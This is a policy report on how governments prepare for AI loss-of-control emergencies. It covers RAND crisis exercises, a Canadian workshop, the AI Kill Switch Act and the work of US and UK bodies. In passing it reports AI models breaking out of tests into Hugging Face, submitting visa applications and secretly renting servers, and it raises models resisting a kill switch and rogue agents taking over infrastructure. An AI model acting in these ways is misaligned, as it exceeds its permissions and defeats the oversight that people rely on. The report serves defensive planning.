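The authority to declare an emergency is probably the hardest part of a plan to write. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A plan could get around some of this uncertainty by setting two levels of emergency. A provisional emergency, lasting perhaps 48 hours, would need only reasonable suspicion, while a full one would need firmer evidence and a minister's approval.

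### Why cyber and disaster plans fit only partly

Plans for floods and cyberattacks already provide duty officers, backup sites and experience of working under pressure. But in an AI emergency, unlike in a flood, officials may see the damage without knowing whether it came from a foreign government, criminals, a faulty product or an AI system acting on its own.

The developer may also be the main suspect in an investigation that depends on its help, because most of the evidence will be on its servers and its own engineers can read it fastest. Even an honest developer may be wrong about what its systems did. OpenAI, for example, was slow to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three similar cases it had missed, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A plan should therefore have officials ask every major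 developer to preserve and check its records, including developers that think they aren't involved.

Turning off a widely used system can also cause an emergency. In June, export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of public use. The Commerce Department was responding to a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards and have them look for flaws in critical infrastructure, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but these included some of Anthropic's own employees, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Brennan Center called the ban "chaotic." An official drafting such an order needs to know whether the company can carry it out as written, and who will lose service if it can't.

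### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Much of the public evidence on how officials might cope comes from RAND. By late 2025 its researchers had run nine crisis scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 player-hours, according to RAND's Girven. Each run lasts two hours, so runs averaged about 13 players. The center that runs the games now reports "hundreds" of simulations on its page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

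In the standard format, players take the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They don't have to prepare. An expert briefs them on events set 12 to 18 months in the future, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads a discussion of what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. Note-takers record what the players disagreed about and which powers, information or plans they wished they had.

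*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

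The players struggled most with not knowing what had caused the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help.

The players also didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In one run, players realized that the AI had probably compromised the communications they were planning to use. They found some steps worth taking whatever the cause of the emergency, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications.

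In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have reached it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players in six runs needed to judge whether such technical claims were true, and that their estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI. In ten runs of Viral Uplift, which begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, 119 players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that the players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning.

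RAND also took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that participants spent time debating whether this was a crisis instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's account of its model, and restricting the developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong product. In the second round, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

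### The Ottawa workshop

On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part, on the condition that no one would reveal who said what. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarizes the results.

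The organizers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for how many developers would lead, which gave 30 futures for 2030. They selected five, mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect those:

- Progress stalls, but people use AI far more widely.
- AI falls just short of AGI and could pass it at any time.
- Several companies or governments each control a superintelligence.
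- One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- No one can control a superintelligence.

The participants discussed what each future would mean for national security, whereas RAND's players manage an unfolding crisis. Those considering the stall thought that wider use of AI would be enough to transform national security. The group considering near-AGI worried that once machines had done a job for long enough, no one would remember how to do it by hand. That is a problem for any recovery plan that relies on manual backups, such as a hospital's paper forms, because the staff might never have used them.

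The group that considered a single, American-controlled superintelligence saw nuclear conflict as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap in power became too wide. They thought that merely believing someone had built superintelligence could be as destabilizing as its actual existence. An emergency plan may therefore need to cover false claims as well as dangerous systems, for example by having experts ready to check such a claim and someone who can call the rival government. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include protocols for a coordinated emergency response in their "no regrets" measures, which would be useful in most or all of the futures.

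### What an exercise can prove

Exercises are good at revealing gaps in a plan. If a dozen experienced people can't work out who has the authority to restrict a model, one run is enough to show that the plan must specify who does. But repeating the exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, because someone invented it, or that a response would work, because the organizers decide what happens next.

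The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency runs may not resemble a real cabinet. Of the 50 people who took part, 33 were analysts at RAND or other research organizations, including 11 of the 12 players in one run. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI, and also invited people those officials recommended. Ministers who think the danger is hype were probably less likely to come, but they would help make the decisions in a real emergency.

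The scenario also shapes what players ask for, because people who have just spent an hour fighting a rogue AI will want better ways to fight one. RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, which should be more informative. For example, if ten groups with a team that could identify the attacker within a day recommended the same actions as ten groups without one, the team might not be worth its cost.

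Even though the emergency is invented, a drill can supply real evidence that discussions can't. For example, officials might call eight companies on a Sunday night and reach someone with the authority to act at only three.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running and shut a system down completely. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days.

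After an incident, the secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

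The policy analyst Adam Thierer doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the official standard and do no more. His point about speed is fair, but a company required to maintain a working switch could also use it without waiting for an official to call. Semafor raises the more basic problem that a capable model might resist the switch, so regulators should require evidence from realistic tests that the switch works.

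Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power, and the bill's wording partly supports his concern. The bill's definition of loss of control includes a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A chatbot that learned to flatter customers could arguably qualify, so a hostile secretary could usually find a reason to issue an order. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. Lawmakers could easily add a limit similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act, under which a provisional order would end after 45 days.

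TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a sudden shutdown could also harm businesses that depend on the system. The bill partly addresses this by directing regulators to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. The bill can't do much about models people have already downloaded.

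The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "structured testing," and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials might need the power when a model leaves its test environment, so the exclusion should end at that point.

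In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

Under the bill, the secretary can give orders only after determining that an incident has occurred, and only to the company "at issue." In the first hours, no one may know which company that is, a problem that anyone drafting a similar law should consider.

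### Thirty-two hours without an owner

In an invented example, an AI emergency starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The country has a 40-page plan for such an emergency, but it assigns every task to "the lead department" or "relevant authorities" without naming anyone.

| Hour | What happens | Where the plan stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A card-payment company reports an intruder that changes its methods every few minutes. The cyber agency opens an ordinary case. | The plan doesn't specify which cases the government's AI institute should hear about. |
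| 2 | A hospital reports the same intruder. An analyst suspects an AI agent running on a model from a company called Calder. | She emails the institute's general inbox, which no one reads on Friday nights. |
| 5 | The agency reaches a Calder engineer. The intruder could be a customer's agent, a stolen copy, one of Calder's research agents or another company's model. Calder can't tell which. | The engineer has no authority to suspend anything. |
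| 9 | The cyber agency asks the technology ministry to declare an emergency. | The technology ministry thinks an attack is the interior ministry's job. The interior ministry wants proof that this is more than a crime. |
| 14 | The intelligence service suspects a foreign state and wants secrecy. The health ministry wants to warn hospitals. | No one at the meeting can overrule either of them. |
| 20 | Calder says it will suspend its model only if ordered to, because ambulance dispatchers use it. | The law allows orders only against the company "responsible," and no one has a list of essential users. |
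| 26 | A neighboring country reports similar attacks and asks whom to call. | Three officials call back and give three different accounts. |
| 32 | The prime minister personally orders Calder to suspend its model. | The lawyers still disagree about whether the order is legal. |

If the intruder had reached two organizations by hour 2 and the number doubled every six hours, it would have reached 64 by hour 32. On Wednesday, a cloud provider finds that one of Calder's own research agents had been renting its servers since Thursday. Officials could have asked for the rental records on Friday night, but the plan listed no contact at the provider.

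If each decision has a named owner, the duty officer brings the cyber agency and the AI institute together at hour 3. At hour 6, the official responsible declares a provisional emergency because two essential services are under attack and no one can explain why. At hour 8, when the intruder has reached four organizations, she orders Calder to suspend its model for 48 hours for everyone except the essential users on a list drawn up months earlier. She also asks cloud providers to search their records.

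She could easily be wrong that Calder is responsible. Suppose the suspension costs $60 million, each attack causes $5 million of damage, and suspending the model stops the attacks if Calder's system is behind them. Acting at hour 8 instead of hour 32 would then save 60 organizations $300 million, so the early order is worth its cost if there is more than a 20 percent chance that Calder's system is the cause. A law that required proof would usually make her wait too long, but a power to act on suspicion should be brief and open to quick review by a court.

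### Preparing for the wrong emergency

A plan can name who is responsible and still fail if it prepares them for the wrong event. Before Covid-19, many people assumed Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. It had a national strategy for pandemic flu, and in 2016 it had rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus.

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in July 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). Planners had concentrated on influenza, but Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus. The Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* also found that "groupthink" had often undermined expert advice. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in the UK had died with Covid, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry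 calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Better preparation might have prevented some of those deaths.

AI planners could make the same mistake by rehearsing only for cyberattacks. Robot Insurgency and all three European exercises began with one, which is a sensible place to start after the events of 2026. But an AI emergency could also begin with an engineered virus, the sudden loss of a foreign model, or the discovery that a widely used system has been giving subtly wrong medical advice for a month. In the last case, governments would have no attacker to identify, and their most urgent task would be to find the affected patients.

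A government can test its plan by running each of these events through the same six parts. If the plan works only when the cyber agency is in charge, it covers only cyber incidents.

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute. That would be much too infrequent for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five months, it will grow about 150-fold in three years. An exercise every six months would be more reasonable, with someone who didn't write the plan choosing the emergency and keeping it secret until the exercise begins.

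## Assigning the work, granting powers and keeping the plan current

Someone has to organize these exercises, pay for them and fix whatever goes wrong in them. By December 2026 the United States had two bodies that might do this for advanced AI, one created by Congress and the other by the president. Britain had divided the work among several bodies.

### The Pentagon's committee

The US Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee and gave seats to the holders of 13 senior defense posts, including the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Besides forecasting AI and drafting policy, the committee must assess whether commanders could override an AI system, what money and staff advanced AI would require, and how to defend against an adversary's AI. It must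 meet at least every three months, and the unclassified part of its report must be public. The committee closes on December 31, 2027.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this is happening. The Pentagon had until April 1 to set up the committee. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either, so the committee may have met in private.

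Congress has asked about the committee at least once. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Senator Jim Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee, such as how the United States would detect a secret Chinese data center. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has a seat on the committee by law. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee six weeks after the April deadline, describes the department's AI plans but does not mention the committee.

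Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could still be valuable, because programs inside the Pentagon compete fiercely for leaders' attention and a report to Congress is hard to ignore. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. If each meeting lasts two hours, the committee will have at most eight hours to cover six large subjects. Its busy members may leave the work to subordinates, who can write a report but can't settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy.

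The members also run the organizations whose use of AI they are supposed to assess. Kraus points out that, under the Pentagon's AI strategy, they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." Such a committee can make the department act, but it is unlikely to conclude that the department is moving too fast.

### The White House task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

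According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects, which include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

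At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability." It may not be fully independent, because the council's co-chair, David Sacks, is also an outside participant in the task force.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair from the Pentagon, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification." The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. NDTV reports that the task force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement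 and consumer protection, but that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Michael's post also gives him a seat on the Pentagon's committee. The two reports are due less than two weeks apart, so he is well placed to make sure that they use the same definition of AGI and that the two bodies don't each assume the other will plan for an emergency.

### Britain's division of labor

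In Britain, the Government Office for Science writes the scenarios, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, and departments make policy in their own fields. The Government Office for Science can only advise. Ministers set up AISI in 2023 inside the science and technology department, but no law gave it powers over companies, so it has depended on developers' cooperation.

This arrangement helps because the people who measure a danger don't have to defend a policy about it. For example, AISI could publish a result on Astra that contradicted OpenAI's own test. A testing team that also had to promote AI adoption might have been tempted to leave that result out.

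The disadvantage is that no department may be clearly responsible for acting on a finding. Suppose AISI discovers that a cheap model can break into ordinary hospital networks. The health department controls hospital budgets, the cyber agency advises on defenses, and the science department deals with the developer. Each could reasonably wait for the others. The Covid-19 Inquiry found a similar weakness in British planning, and recommended that the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, lead preparation for emergencies that affect the whole of society, as one caused by AI could.

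| | Pentagon committee | Super Intelligence Force | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Prepare the military for AI up to and including AGI | Coordinate federal AI policy and report on risks and opportunities | Scenarios, testing and policy, in separate bodies |
| Members | Senior officers and defense officials | Heads of agencies, with some outside participants | Government scientists, testers and departmental officials |
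| Deadline | January 31, 2027 | About February 12, 2027 | None for the whole |
| Powers | Members' existing authority in the Pentagon | Existing powers of the agencies involved | Advice and voluntary testing, plus departments' existing powers |
| Independence | Low, since members assess their own organizations | Low, since it reports to the president and his chief of staff | Higher for scenarios and testing, though both are inside government |

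### Does a task force need a law?

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the force would produce real protections or only good publicity, Hindustan Times reports.

Recent history supports Trahan. The abandoned US reporting rule came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Companies have little reason to build their systems around a policy they expect to last only until the next election.

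One argument for the task force is that it first met 11 days after Trump announced it, whereas the Pentagon's committee may not have met at all, even though it has a basis in law. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and mentions the risk-management models used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve.

Those two agencies are odd examples of government by dialogue, because both can inspect companies and penalize them. Under Clayton's chairmanship, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Banks talk to their regulators partly because they know they could be penalized if they don't. The task force, by contrast, is looking at what the government can do with its existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump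 Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

A task force is a reasonable way to start, as long as it hands its work to something more permanent. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. If the February report recommends such a requirement and Congress enacts it, the task force will have been useful even if the next president disbands it.

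### Definitions that can change

Whoever drafts that law will have to decide how much of it an agency may change later. If the statute fixes a definition, companies can tell whether the law covers them, and officials can't broaden the definition to punish a critic. But the definition may become outdated. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could match the ability of a model at the original threshold with only about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, and the rule wouldn't cover the new model.

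A badly chosen threshold can miss important systems from the first day. The defense act that created the committee also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. It defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year, and excludes those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. The definition would include an assistant that helps 600 people book meeting rooms but not one that helps 40 analysts choose targets.

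Leaving a term vague doesn't solve the problem. The act also tells officials to create "governance structures" without defining them, which makes it hard for Congress to judge whether the officials have succeeded. And in 2024 US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If Congress wants an agency to update a definition, it should explicitly give it that power. Congress did something close to this for rules on American investment in Chinese technology, some of which depend on how much computing power went into an AI system. Kraus notes that the Treasury now has clear authority to modify them.

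A proposed amendment to the next defense act combines both approaches. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would define AGI broadly in law, as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack and self-improvement. The Pentagon would maintain its own more detailed tiers of AGI to guide its intelligence gathering and purchasing, and could revise them without waiting for Congress. Because the tiers would be internal, a mistake in them would not directly impose a new duty on any company.

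An agency that can change what companies have to do needs tighter limits. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk through a "delegated act," a rule that fills in or amends parts of a law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, and can extend that period by another three. The US Congress can't keep this kind of veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a law. But Congress can set limits beforehand. For example, it could let an agency move a threshold by up to a factor of ten after publishing its evidence, and reserve larger changes for itself.

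These limits guard against capture by industry as well as misuse by government. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows how an administration might misuse a flexible definition. Capture is harder to notice. A large developer can afford to answer every consultation on a technical threshold, while a hospital or a small charity may never answer one. After a few years of revisions, the definition might end up tailored to the largest companies' products. An agency should therefore publish who asked for each change and pay some independent experts to respond to consultations.

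### When powers should expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review date only requires someone to reconsider the law, which stays in force in the meantime. The difference matters most when a legislature is too divided or busy to act, because only the law with a sunset clause then expires.

Emergency powers should have a sunset clause, so that a government that wants to keep them must argue for renewing them. Incident reporting and testing requirements are better suited to review dates, because if they expired automatically, a company that disliked them could end them by delaying the renewal vote.

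The Pentagon's committee has a set end date but no review date. After its report, it has 11 months left with nothing more to deliver. Basumallik and colleagues think that updating the policies and spreading them through the department during this period could matter more than the report, but that Congress will have to push for this work. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the committee could close just as the systems it was preparing for arrive. Congress could extend the committee in one of its annual defense acts.

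Xavier suggests reviewing the plan every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses, new models and dependence on suppliers. With six-monthly reviews, officials using the British scenarios of June 2026 would have reconsidered the dates in those scenarios in December, a month after forecasters changed their own predictions to much earlier dates. To keep the review from becoming a formality, governments could require the person in charge to name at least one assumption that now looks wrong, or explain in writing why none does.

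### Who will do the work

Staffing may be a bigger problem than legal powers. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The article covers findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

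The Pentagon's use of AI is growing quickly. Stanley told Congress that the department's platform for frontier AI had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. He noted that frontier developers had raised over $120 billion in 2025, and concluded that the department should use commercial innovation instead of competing with it. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but a department that relies on a company for its tools, and for its understanding of their flaws, will find it hard to oversee that company.

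Harrigan's amendment is meant to address this. At least half the technical staff working on AGI would need a graduate education in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and staff could spend 90 days or more working at an AI company. The Pentagon would report every year on how many posts it had filled, how long people stayed and how its pay compared with industry's. Congress would have learned of the seven empty posts from such a report, without an audit.

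Exchanges keep skills current, but they have drawbacks. If every member of a ten-person team spent 90 days a year at a company, two or three would always be away. Some might also hope for a job at the company and assess it too leniently when they returned. A government could reduce this risk by barring staff from assessing a company for a year after working there.

The simplest way to tell whether a legislature is serious is to look at its spending decisions. Congress gave the steering committee no budget, but in the same act it authorized $150 million a year for two years to run the investment program. That is about nine times the annual amount the Treasury had requested for the program in early 2024.

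### What European experts considered most important

A survey of European specialists gives some support to putting staff before drafting. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, in which experts answer several rounds of questions without knowing who else is taking part. The method is designed to find out where experts disagree and why, whereas an ordinary Delphi study is designed to bring them toward agreement.

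The team invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and nonprofits. The second round asked how important various features were for keeping the EU's AI regulation up to date:

| Feature | Share who called it somewhat or very important |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 84% |
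| Updating the rules through delegated and similar acts | 78% |
| A definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology | 61% |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 50% |

In the first round, 81 percent thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second, 80 percent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. One respondent said self-regulation had already failed in Britain, where developers had promised early access for testing but had not provided it.

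Only 18 people answered the question about features, and 12 of them gave resources the top mark. The five policymakers, who worked at the European Commission or Parliament, may have had an interest in a larger AI Office, but even if all five gave the top mark, at least seven of the other 13 respondents did too. The result on self-regulation is weaker evidence because only one person from industry took part in that round. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of participants may have favored formal regulation.

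The study also found a gap between what experts wanted and what they expected. For example, 86 percent thought strong global governance of AI by 2030 was desirable, but only 28 percent thought it likely. Many experts praised public participation in their comments, yet it came last when they had to rank priorities. One explained that governments first need to define the decisions that participation would feed into.

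This is good advice for a ministry. Ordinary people are well qualified to say how many weeks of delay to a new medicine they would accept for a safer model, or which services must keep a human in charge, though they can't be expected to set a threshold for training compute. A government could put two or three such questions to a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that hears evidence before it decides, and commit to answering its recommendations in writing before the next revision of the plan. The Super Intelligence Force has promised to consult consumers, religious groups and civil liberties advocates, but they can't tell from that promise which decisions they can still change.

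### A checklist for any plan

The table below lists eight questions to ask about any government's plan for advanced AI. The last column applies them to the Pentagon's committee, using the law that created it and information that was public by early December 2026.

| Question | A good answer | The Pentagon's committee |
|---|---|---|
| What does the plan assume? | A definition of AGI, a range of dates and the policies it takes for granted | Partly. The law requires forecasts over several time horizons but doesn't define AGI. |
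| Where does its information come from? | Named sources, including some that companies don't control | Partly. The Pentagon's intelligence chief is a member, but the committee can't demand records from developers. |
| What would trigger action? | Measurements or events, each with a response | No. The law doesn't ask for any. |
| Who owns each task? | One named official, with a deputy | Partly. The deputy secretary must deliver the report, but no one has to carry out its recommendations. |
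| What legal power do they have? | The specific law, and its limits | Partly. The members can act inside the Pentagon but have no new power over companies. |
| Who pays? | A sum of money and a number of staff | No. The committee has neither of its own. |
| When did they last rehearse it? | A date, and a list of what went wrong | No. The law doesn't require an exercise. |
| When will they revise it? | A date within six months | No. There is only an end date. |

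The committee doesn't fully meet the standard on any question, although a good report in January could change that. The deputy secretary could define AGI, propose triggers, name an owner for each recommendation, and set dates for an exercise and a revision, all without a new law. He could also lend the committee a few full-time staff. Congress would need to act only to grant access to companies' records and power over the companies.
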